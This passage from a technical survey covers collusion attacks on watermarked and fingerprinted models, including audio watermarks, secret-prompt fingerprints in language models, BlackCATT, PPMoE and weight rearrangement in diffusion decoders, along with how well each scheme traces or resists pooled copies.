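positive at every position $j$, where $b_{ij}$ is colluder $i$'s bit and $t_j$ is the target's. If the decoder reads a 1 wherever the weighted share of 1s exceeds one half, the output is then the target's payload. This works best against the decoder that behaves most predictably. It succeeded in 92.3% of attempts against TimbreWM and in about 1% against VoiceMark and WMCodec.

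These figures may overstate the risk in practice, for two reasons. The attackers aimed only at the ten easiest targets in each trial, so they could not choose whom to frame. They also had to know other users' payloads, which a distributor would normally keep secret. Plain averaging can also implicate an innocent user, but only if the payload decoded afterward happens to be assigned to one. With 1,000 recipients and 16-bit payloads, that would happen about 1.5% of the time.

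Liu, Li and colleagues also tried rejecting outputs decoded with low confidence, which protects innocent users but doesn't catch any colluders. Their screen uses the lowest and average confidence across the bits, and how much the confidence varies, with thresholds set to keep about 95% of genuine single copies. For coalitions of eight, it rejected every averaged copy from the three bit-based systems, 77.7% of those from VoiceMark and 88.0% of those from WMCodec.

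The study tested only averaging. Its two-copy results also cover the median, but it did not test the maximum, or the median of three or more recordings. Without a code, the systems offer no guarantee against either. The screen depends on averaging to weaken the evidence for the bits that differ, so it might also do worse against other operations.

### Random subsets of secret prompts

In a language model, the triggers can be secret prompts, each paired with an unusual answer. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, embedded 24,576 such pairs in Llama-3.1-8B without significantly reducing its performance. Earlier methods with natural-sounding prompts could embed only a few hundred. The improvement comes mainly from how the owner chooses each answer. The owner skips the most likely next words, which together account for 80% of the probability,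 and picks one of the next three at random. This makes the answer unusual but still sensible, so the model has to change less to learn it.

Nasery and colleagues put each of $M$ secret prompt-response pairs into each copy of the model independently with probability $p$, so that some pairs end up in all the colluders' copies. If every copy had its own pairs, colluders could spot a secret prompt whenever their copies' answers differed. Whenever a suspect model gives a secret response, every copy that holds that pair gains a point, and the owner accuses the recipient of the copy with the highest score.

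This is a random binary code with the same bias at every position, where a 1 means that the copy has learned the pair. Nuida and colleagues proved that, for a given code and scoring rule, accusing only the top scorer never errs more often than accusing everyone above a threshold. But this method always accuses someone, so the owner needs separate evidence that the suspect is a marked copy.

The counterpart of the marking assumption is that the coalition must give any answer on which all its copies agree. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluders, Nasery and colleagues set $p$ to 0.243 and found almost perfect detection once $M$ exceeded 2,048, or about 500 pairs per copy. The expected scores show why:

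| What three colluders do when their copies disagree | Secret responses given | Score of a colluder | Score of an innocent recipient | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 29 | 29 | 7 | 10 |
| Give the majority answer | 304 | 212 | 74 | 19 |
| Give the minority answer | 885 | 315 | 215 | 8 |

These three attacks are the counterparts of the minimum, the median and the modified negative. The counterpart of the maximum would give the secret response whenever any copy gives it, which would expose every colluder's full list. The simulations also included a more careful attack, in which the coalition gives some extra secret responses that only one member's copy gives, spread evenly across the members. Relative to the noise, this raises innocent recipients' scores faster than any single colluder's. By the same arithmetic, the best number of extra responses for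 the coalition reduces the gap to about six standard deviations, which is still enough to pick a colluder out of 2,048 recipients.

The proof covers every such strategy for coalitions of up to $K$ members. It sets $p = 1/(2K)$ and relies on the pairs that all $K$ colluders hold, which are only a fraction $p^K$ of the total. If there are $F$ of them, an innocent recipient reaches the top colluder's score with probability at most $e^{-F/(2K)}$, even after the best choice of extra responses. For $N$ copies and a failure probability of $\delta$, it is then enough to have

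$$M = O\!\left(2^K K^{K+1}\log\frac N\delta\right)$$

For 2,048 copies and a 1% risk, the constants give a requirement of about 1,700 pairs for two colluders, 33,000 for three and 850,000 for four. With $M$ pairs in total and $K$ colluders, each copy holds $M/(2K)$ pairs, or about 400, 5,600 and 106,000 respectively. The proven guarantee therefore covers up to three colluders within the demonstrated capacity of 24,576 pairs per copy. Simulations suggest that the real requirement is much lower, but exponential growth is still worse than the $c^2$ growth of Tardos's code.

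Nasery and colleagues consider this acceptable because $K$ colluders must run $K$ models for every query, which makes large coalitions uneconomic. That is true when colluders combine answers, but if they combine weights, they get a single network that costs no more to run than one copy.

They didn't test such coalitions, either by averaging or by taking a maximum or median of each weight. In the closest test, they averaged a marked model with an unmarked one in equal parts, and 61% to 74% of 1,024 pairs survived. This resembles two colluders averaging their models when only one of them holds a given pair. When the marked model contributed only a fifth of the average, about one pair in ten survived. They didn't measure how many pairs survive when every colluder holds them, which is the case the guarantee depends on. The theorem would apply to a maximum or median of weights only if the pooled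 network kept those shared responses, and nothing in the training ensures that.

### Training against simulated coalitions

Earlier work on federated learning had shown that shared responses can easily disappear, and had used triggers to trace colluders only in digit-recognition networks. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) used larger networks and harder image tasks, with 10 or 100 classes. With ordinary training, the distributor could trace a single leaker but not a coalition, because the averaged network's responses to the triggers were largely unrelated to those of the colluders' copies.

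BlackCATT trains the copies to satisfy the marking assumption. As in the earlier schemes, each data owner $j$ has a secret list of labels $W_j$ for a shared set of triggers, here 250, with one Tardos-code symbol per class. While marking owner $j$'s copy, the aggregator samples five other owners, averages $j$'s weights with each of theirs in turn, and adds the loss

$$L_j^{\text{CA}} = \sum_{m}\min\Big(\mathrm{CE}\big(W_j,\tfrac{\theta_j+\theta_m}{2}\big),\ \mathrm{CE}\big(W_m,\tfrac{\theta_j+\theta_m}{2}\big)\Big)$$

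CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the listed labels. Taking the minimum means that training penalises the averaged network only when its labels differ from both owners' labels. The aggregator also adjusts the trigger images so that smaller differences between copies are enough to produce different labels. For networks whose copies would otherwise diverge, it adds a term that keeps their outputs on ordinary images similar.

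At the end of training with 20 data owners, the distributor caught at least one colluder in every test with two colluders. With five, it caught none of them in 54% of tests on the 10-class task, but caught at least one in every test on the 100-class task. A larger alphabet lets each trigger separate the owners more finely, though the two tasks also used different networks. When colluders pruned and retrained the averaged network, detection remained likely for up to three colluders with 10 classes and four with 100.

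Colluders who leak copies early in training are hard to trace. On the 10-class task, a copy from round 250 of 1,500 already had an accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 87.6% at the end. When two colluders leaked an average of such early copies and the distributor used the final triggers, it caught neither of them in any test. With the triggers saved at round 250, it still missed both in 63% of tests. More computation on the triggers in each round makes the protection work earlier. On the 100-class task, adjusting the triggers five times per round instead of once reduced the miss rate for an early leak by two colluders from 72% to 43%.

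Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues also tested random layer sampling, a form of interleaving in which the coalition takes each whole layer from a randomly chosen member. Tracing remained mostly effective even though training had simulated only averaging, an encouraging sign that it may also withstand other attacks not simulated in training.

The BlackCATT researchers did not test a maximum, or a median of three or more copies. Tardos's limit on false accusations would still hold under either attack as long as the pooled network's answers were independent of innocent owners' labels. BlackCATT weakens that condition because it adjusts the triggers using every owner's labels. To check the effect, the researchers deliberately allowed a 10% risk of false accusation, and measured at most 4.2% for innocent owners after a real leak and 8.4% for unrelated networks. The other half of the guarantee, catching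 a colluder, depends on the pooled network outputting labels that some colluder holds. BlackCATT's training encourages this for averages of two copies, but whether it happens for any other combination has to be measured.

### Counting symbols in averaged weights

An owner who can inspect the weights of a model made by averaging copies can learn much more than one symbol per position. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) use this in PPMoE, the scheme they present in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word or word fragment. PPMoE trains small weight changes, called adapters, that make the router pick a particular expert when a secret trigger appears in the prompt.

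Each licensee has a codeword of $k$ positions, with $q$ possible symbols at each, and each symbol at each position has its own adapter. The default of 16 positions and four symbols needs 64 adapters. To make a copy, the owner adds the 16 adapters that match the licensee's codeword to the original weights, which took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds for the two models timed. With up to 10,000 licensees, the owner correctly identified every unaltered copy.

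Because the adapters are simply added, an average of copies has an exact form:

$$\overline W - W = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{v=1}^{q} f_{i,v}\,U_{i,v}$$

$W$ is the original weight matrix, $U_{i,v}$ is the adapter for symbol $v$ at position $i$, and $f_{i,v}$ is the share of colluders who hold that symbol. The owner knows everything except the shares, finds them by regression, and then looks for the coalition that would produce them. If the evidence is ambiguous, the owner accuses nobody.

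Jiang and colleagues build codes for the same kind of reading but set the stricter requirement that the tracing algorithm exactly identify any coalition up to a given size. PPMoE draws its codewords at random, as Tardos did, and relies on different coalitions usually having different shares. The table shows the largest coalitions for which the owner identified all the colluders, or at least one, in every trial.

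| Symbols, positions | Nominal bits | 100 licensees: all / one | 1,000 licensees: all / one | 10,000 licensees: all / one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | 16 | 5 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 4, 16 | 32 | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 4, 32 | 64 | 64 / 100 | 16 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 16, 8 | 32 | 64 / 100 | 20 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 16, 12 | 48 | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

The entries of 100 mean little, since a coalition of all 100 licensees leaves no innocent person to accuse. A 48-bit codeword is far too short to resist 20 colluders who can write any symbol, but it was enough here because the owner read the exact shares. All five language models gave identical results, which suggests that the regression is nearly error-free and that only the codewords limit tracing.

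A counting argument gives the limit. Among $c$ colluders, the $q$ symbols at one position can occur in $\binom{c+q-1}{q-1}$ different combinations of counts, so identifying every coalition of $c$ among $n$ licensees requires

$$\binom nc \le \binom{c+q-1}{q-1}^{k}$$

With eight positions, four symbols and 10,000 licensees, there are about 50 million pairs and at most 100 million possible readings. Random codewords don't spread the pairs evenly over those readings, so many pairs produce the same reading, and the owner could not reliably identify even two colluders. For larger codes, the condition is necessary but far from sufficient.

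The collusion tests used only equal averages and full access to the weights. Unequal shares needn't help the coalition. If two colluders contribute 70% and 30%, a precise reading gives 0.7 for one colluder's symbols and 0.3 for the other's, which reveals both codewords. Liu, Shin and Wang didn't test a more promising attack, which would use the structure of the marks. Each adapter changes a weight matrix in at most 16 independent directions, so the difference between two default copies is confined to at most 512 directions. Colluders could try to find those directions and remove the components along them, though this would degrade the model somewhat.

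They also did not test a maximum or a median of three or more copies. The counting argument applies only to averages, because after any other operation the pooled weights are no longer a simple sum of adapters. There is still some reason to expect the regression to work. In a default copy, the change to each weight is a sum of 16 adapter entries. If these sums are roughly normal, with similar spread in every copy, the arguments for normally distributed marks apply, and the maximum or median should leave each colluder's share near $1/c$ with added noise. The regression combines very many weights, so the noise in each share could be small. But with 20 colluders, neighbouring counts differ by only 0.05, and a slight bias towards some members' copies could make the owner misread the counts.

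## Making pooled models unusable, 2025–2026

The schemes described so far help a distributor find out who made a pooled copy, and they assume that the copy works. A distributor can also try to make pooled copies unusable by giving every recipient a network that does the same job with its weights arranged differently. Each copy works on its own, but a coalition that combines copies weight by weight mixes weights that don't correspond. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (June 2026), Fei, Dai and colleagues tested this idea on an image generator, combining copies by averaging and by three non-linear operations.

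### Why an average of networks usually works

A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated, non-linear way, so the midpoint between two good networks could easily be a bad one. In practice it often isn't. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, attribute this mainly to a shared starting point. Networks fine-tuned from the same trained network usually stay in one "basin", a connected region of weight settings where the loss is low. Two networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ have linear mode connectivity if the loss $\mathcal L$ stays low all along the straight line between them:

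$$\mathcal L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2\big) \le \max\big(\mathcal L(\theta_1),\mathcal L(\theta_2)\big)+\varepsilon \qquad \text{for } 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The distance between the networks matters too. Suppose two copies are a distance $d$ apart. After training, the loss is roughly flat around each of them, and suppose its slope changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. The average lies $d/2$ from either copy, so its loss can exceed theirs by at most

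$$\frac K2\left(\frac d2\right)^2 = \frac{K d^2}{8}$$

which is the bound that Song and Zheng give. Marked copies are close to ideal for colluders in this respect, because the distributor makes them all from one network and changes each as little as possible.

Averaging the weights of networks trained from different random starts usually gives a poor network, even when the originals perform equally well. One reason is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. A layer's $n$ neurons can be put in any of $n!$ orders without changing the output, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Song and Zheng point out that even averaging a network with a reordered copy of itself generally gives a network that doesn't work. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes earlier methods that match up the neurons of separately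 trained networks before averaging them, so that the average has a low loss. Averaging can therefore fail because of how the weights are arranged, even if the networks have learned much the same thing, and a distributor can cause that failure on purpose.

### Two neurons in four arrangements

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) defines a symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists three well-known kinds. A distributor can reorder the neurons, multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, or flip the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights.

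A two-neuron network can show how each of these affects a coalition. It takes inputs $a$ and $b$ and computes $a-b$. Neuron 1 passes on $a$, neuron 2 passes on $b$, and the output adds the first and subtracts the second. The table shows three other arrangements that also compute $a-b$, and the result when a coalition combines each with the original.

| Copy | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output weights | Average with original | Maximum with original |
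|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $a$ | $b$ | 1, −1 | $a-b$ | $a-b$ |
| Neurons swapped | $b$ | $a$ | −1, 1 | 0 | $2a+2b$ |
| Neuron 1 scaled by 4 | $4a$ | $b$ | ¼, −1 | $1.56a-b$ | $4a-b$ |
| Both signs flipped | $-a$ | $-b$ | −1, 1 | 0 | $a+b$ |

Averaging with the swapped copy makes both neurons compute $(a+b)/2$ and cancels the output weights 1 and −1, so the pooled network outputs zero. Taking the maximum of each weight instead makes both neurons compute $a+b$ and sets both output weights to 1, so the pooled network outputs a wrong signal at full strength.

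With three copies, the median can undo some of these arrangements. If three colluders' copies scale neuron 1's incoming weights by 1, 2 and 4 and its outgoing weights by 1, ½ and ¼, the median factors are 2 and ½, which cancel, so the neuron works normally. Averaging the same copies would make its contribution 36% too large. The median also undoes sign flips on their own, because the majority sign is the same on both sides of the neuron. It doesn't undo reordering, because in a large layer three random orders usually put three different neurons at the same position, and the median of their weights matches none of them. A distributor worried about medians therefore shouldn't rely on scaling or sign flips alone.

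The example network has no activation function, the non-linear step that most networks apply to each neuron's value. Reordering neurons works with any activation that treats them all alike. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, also allows scaling by positive factors. ReLU doesn't allow sign flips, so a distributor can use them only in parts of a network that have no activation, or have one that treats positive and negative values symmetrically.

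### Defences against merging

Researchers first used these symmetries against model merging rather than watermark collusion. Many people merge models fine-tuned from the same public original to combine their skills, and a company that publishes a model may not want others to merge it into theirs. Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, reorder the published model's neurons and rescale its attention heads, the components that relate different parts of the input to each other. They choose the order that moves the weights as far as possible from the public original.

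In *Model Unmerging*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) modify only the attention layers, where they can mix weights with random invertible matrices rather than just reorder or rescale them. Merging a protected model with another reduced performance by over 95% in most cases. An authorised user who knows the matrices can restore the original weights. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) describes a defence that also changes how the owner trains the model.

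These defences protect one published model from being merged with others. A distributor with many recipients must give each one a different arrangement, because colluders whose copies share an arrangement can average them as easily as before.

### Pooled image generators

Fei, Dai and colleagues extend the method for marking image generators that Fei and others had published in 2023. They add a small module to the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2, the part that turns the generator's compressed internal image into pixels. The module has 128 channels and computes

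$$F^{(2)} = W^{(2)} * \big(\gamma\cdot (W^{(1)} * F^{(0)}) + \beta\big)$$

where $F^{(0)}$ is its input, $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are two sets of weights, and $*$ stands for convolution. As in the 2023 method, the recipient's mark, here 48 bits long, determines the scaling factors $\gamma$ and the offsets $\beta$.

The distributor then puts the 128 channels in a random order for each recipient. It also multiplies each channel's entries in $W^{(1)}$, $W^{(2)}$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by random factors $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$, $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_4$, which may be negative but must satisfy

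$$\alpha_1\alpha_2\alpha_3 = 1, \qquad \alpha_2\alpha_4 = 1$$

The first condition cancels the factors on the path through $\gamma$, and the second cancels those on the path through $\beta$. The module has no activation function, so even sign flips leave the output exactly the same.

The added module increases image generation time by less than 1.5%. From images generated by a single copy, the distributor read 99.6% of the bits correctly and could almost always pick the right recipient out of 10,000.

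Fei, Dai and colleagues measure the damage from collusion with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower values are better, and the unmarked generator scores 23.3. They averaged 20 pairs of copies with random marks. Without the rearrangement, the averaged generators scored 23.6, so the images were as good as before. The decoded bits, however, matched each colluder's mark at only about 75% of positions. Four earlier schemes did about as badly, with bit accuracies of 71–77% and FIDs between 23.7 and 27.8. With the rearrangement, bit accuracy was still about 75%, but the FID rose to 79.5.

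Mixing weights in unequal shares doesn't help the coalition much. Even a pooled copy made from 90% of one colluder's weights and 10% of another's produced badly degraded images. Adding more colluders doesn't help much either. The next results show this using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two versions of a picture. At 30 decibels (dB), the typical pixel error is about 3% of the brightness range, and at 12 dB it is about 25%.

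| Colluders | PSNR, three earlier schemes | PSNR with rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.1–31.0 dB | 12.6 dB |
| 5 | 29.9–31.0 dB | 11.8 dB |
| 10 | 30.0–31.3 dB | 11.4 dB |
| 20 | 30.1–31.2 dB | 11.0 dB |

Fei, Dai and colleagues also tested reordering, scaling and sign flips separately. Each alone caused serious damage when 2 or 10 colluders averaged their copies.

The defence does not make a pooled copy easier to trace. With two colluders, each colluder's mark matches about 36 of the 48 decoded bits. The detector normally requires 41, and if each bit matches with probability 3/4, a colluder reaches that only about 6% of the time. Lowering the requirement to 36 would implicate three or four innocent people among 10,000 recipients by chance. Fei, Dai and colleagues chose prevention partly because they doubt that 48-bit marks are long enough for a tracing code. The defence helps because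 colluders who want to leak a working generator have to leak a single member's copy, which the distributor can trace.

In plots of image error around individual copies, small changes to the module's weights increased the error much more in the rearranged copies than in the others. This could make the rearranged copies more fragile when an honest recipient compresses or modifies the decoder. However, people who customise image generators usually leave the decoder alone, so they can still customise them without touching the module.

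### Averaged weights and majority votes on bits

The bit accuracies for larger coalitions show what averaging weights does to the decoded mark. Suppose the decoder returns the majority symbol at each position. With random marks and an odd number $c$ of colluders, the result matches a given colluder's bit with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2^{c}}\binom{c-1}{(c-1)/2}$$

The second term is half the probability that the other colluders are tied. If the number of colluders is even and ties are decided at random, the probability is the same as with one more colluder. If the decoder instead returned the bit of a randomly chosen colluder, as under interleaving, the probability would be $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2c}$. Fei, Dai and colleagues don't compare their measurements with either rule, so the two predicted columns below are a separate calculation.

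| Colluders | Predicted, majority vote | Predicted, random colluder | Measured, three earlier schemes | Measured, with rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 71.5–75.7% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 60.0% | 66.7–69.2% | 71.3% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 55.0% | 60.8–63.5% | 62.1% |
| 20 | 58.8% | 52.5% | 56.0–57.6% | 58.9% |

The measurements are close to the predictions for a majority vote and well above those for a random colluder. Each comes from a single coalition, so the random choice of marks can shift it by about two percentage points for 3 colluders and one for 20. With 20 colluders, the earlier schemes are slightly below the majority-vote prediction, perhaps because many votes are close and small reading errors can reverse them. For any set of marks, no decoded word can agree with the colluders better on average than the majority word does, so the decoders seem to recover nearly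 everything possible when each bit is read as 0 or 1.

Averaging the weights therefore seems to act as a median on the decoded bits. A simple explanation is that the decoder scores each bit and rounds the score to 0 or 1, and that averaging the weights roughly averages the scores. With two copies, differing bits should tie and come out at random, as Feng and colleagues found for AquaLoRA. Comparing each decoded word with the majority word would be a stronger test than comparing averages. If the pattern holds, a distributor with a long enough tracing code could trace this attack much more easily than interleaving.

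The last column is harder to explain. Copies differ only in the module, and the rearrangement scrambles the mark along with the rest of the module, so an average of rearranged copies should lose much of the mark. When Fei, Dai and colleagues replaced the module's weights with random numbers, the PSNR fell to 12.2 dB and the decoder got 50.3% of the bits right, no better than chance. Yet with equally damaged images from pooled copies, the decoder read the mark as accurately as it did without the rearrangement. They call the loss of accuracy under averaging mathematically inevitable but don't explain why so much of the mark survives. The comparison with a majority vote is better supported for the three earlier schemes.

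### The non-linear tests

Fei, Dai and colleagues also combined pairs of rearranged copies by three non-linear operations:

- Random choice is interleaving, applied weight by weight.
- The power mean squares the two weights, averages the squares and takes the square root.
- The third operation keeps whichever weight has the larger absolute value, along with its sign.

| Operation on two rearranged copies | PSNR | Bit accuracy for each colluder |
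|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.2 dB | 74.5%, 76.5% |
| Power mean | 5.5 dB | 75.6%, 74.7% |
| Larger absolute value | 6.2 dB | 75.2%, 74.5% |

These images are useless. Two of the three operations scored below 6 dB, the least a plain medium-grey picture would score against any image, since none of its pixels can be wrong by more than half the brightness range. They were also much more destructive than averaging. The two-neuron example suggests that this is because averaging mismatched weights mostly weakens the module's output, while choosing between them keeps the output strong but incorrect.

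There was no control test on copies without the rearrangement, so it is less certain how much of the damage comes from the defence. The power mean would probably ruin those copies too. It can't return a negative number, so two identical copies with a weight of −3 would produce +3. The other two operations would probably still give working images, because such copies are nearly the same, but nobody has confirmed this.

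Choosing the weight with the larger absolute value also differs from taking the maximum. For weights of −3 and 2, it gives −3, whereas the maximum is 2. Fei, Dai and colleagues didn't test the ordinary maximum, and they combined only two copies, for which the median is the same as the average. Neither the maximum nor the median would be likely to produce a working generator from fully rearranged copies. With random orders, the maximum would push mismatched weights upwards, and the median of many copies would leave most weights close to zero. But tests on rearranged copies wouldn't show whether these operations damage an ordinary marked generator or its mark, which is more useful to know for the many schemes without this defence.

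### Can colluders realign their copies?

The defence fails if colluders can bring their copies back to a common arrangement, because they can then combine them as before. Fei, Dai and colleagues assume that the colluders know exactly how the method works but not the random seeds behind each arrangement. For a module with $C$ channels, they count at least

$$C!\cdot 2^{2C}$$

possible differences between two copies, from reordering and sign flips alone. For 128 channels, this is more than $10^{292}$, and checking each guess would mean generating an image.

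The theorem rules out realignment by blind guessing but doesn't prove that there is no shortcut. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about $4\times10^{26}$ keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand. The security analysis also assumes that the seeds are private, but the method as described derives them from each user's ID, so a distributor would need to combine the ID with a secret key.

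Evidence on related defences is discouraging. Wang and colleagues reported that merging could often recover up to 95% of performance despite the reordering that Wei and colleagues use. They considered their own defence much harder to reverse because an alignment method recovered only about 5% of the original performance. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) then described an attack that largely undid both defences and two others, restoring merged models to as much as 97% of their unprotected performance. On eight image tasks, Wang and colleagues' defence had cut average accuracy from 67% to 5%, and the attack restored it to 66%.

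Guo and colleagues also propose a stronger defence that changes how the owner fine-tunes the model. Under the same attack, it limited the pooled model's accuracy to 27%, with little loss in the performance of the model on its own. They didn't test the module of Fei, Dai and colleagues, which may resist better because it is built differently. Until someone tests it, distributors should treat its protection as unproven against colluders who do more than combine the unmodified weights.

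Colluders might also repair a pooled generator by training it further. Fei, Dai and colleagues expect that recovering from damage this severe would take considerable effort, but they don't measure how much.

### Combining images, and a decoder tied to its mark

Rearranging weights doesn't stop a coalition from combining images. Each colluder's copy still works normally, so the coalition can make the same picture with every copy and then combine the pixels. *The Stable Signature* reports that collusion on images has the same effect on the mark as averaging its generators' weights. The coalition has to do extra computation for each picture and doesn't get a single generator to leak. However, it can again use the maximum or median, now on pixels, and neither study gives results for these attacks.

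*Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (Lei, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes DistriMark, a scheme that makes pooled copies fail in a different way. A diffusion model starts each picture from random noise, and DistriMark puts the user's mark in that noise. Extra connections carry the starting noise directly to the decoder. The distributor trains the decoder to produce normal pictures from marked noise and garbage from any other noise, so a user can't avoid the mark by supplying fresh noise. In one configuration, the PSNR was 30.8 dB with marked noise and 14.7 dB with ordinary noise.

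Lei and colleagues report that image quality drops significantly when two users average their weights. They attribute this to the different marks in the two users' decoders, but give no figures and didn't test a maximum or median. Their scheme produced this kind of failure before the one by Fei, Dai and colleagues, who present theirs as the first to resist collusion proactively. Lei and colleagues' scheme may also make it harder to combine images. Each user's copy starts from differently marked noise, so two copies should generate different images from the same prompt, and averaging those images would give something like a double exposure.

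The scheme has a weakness that matters more for innocent users than for the distributor. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that one user could fine-tune their own decoder on another user's output until it accepts that user's mark. They point out that this doesn't break the security mechanism, since the decoder still requires a mark. But the first user's pictures would then carry the other user's mark, so the distributor would trace them to the wrong person.
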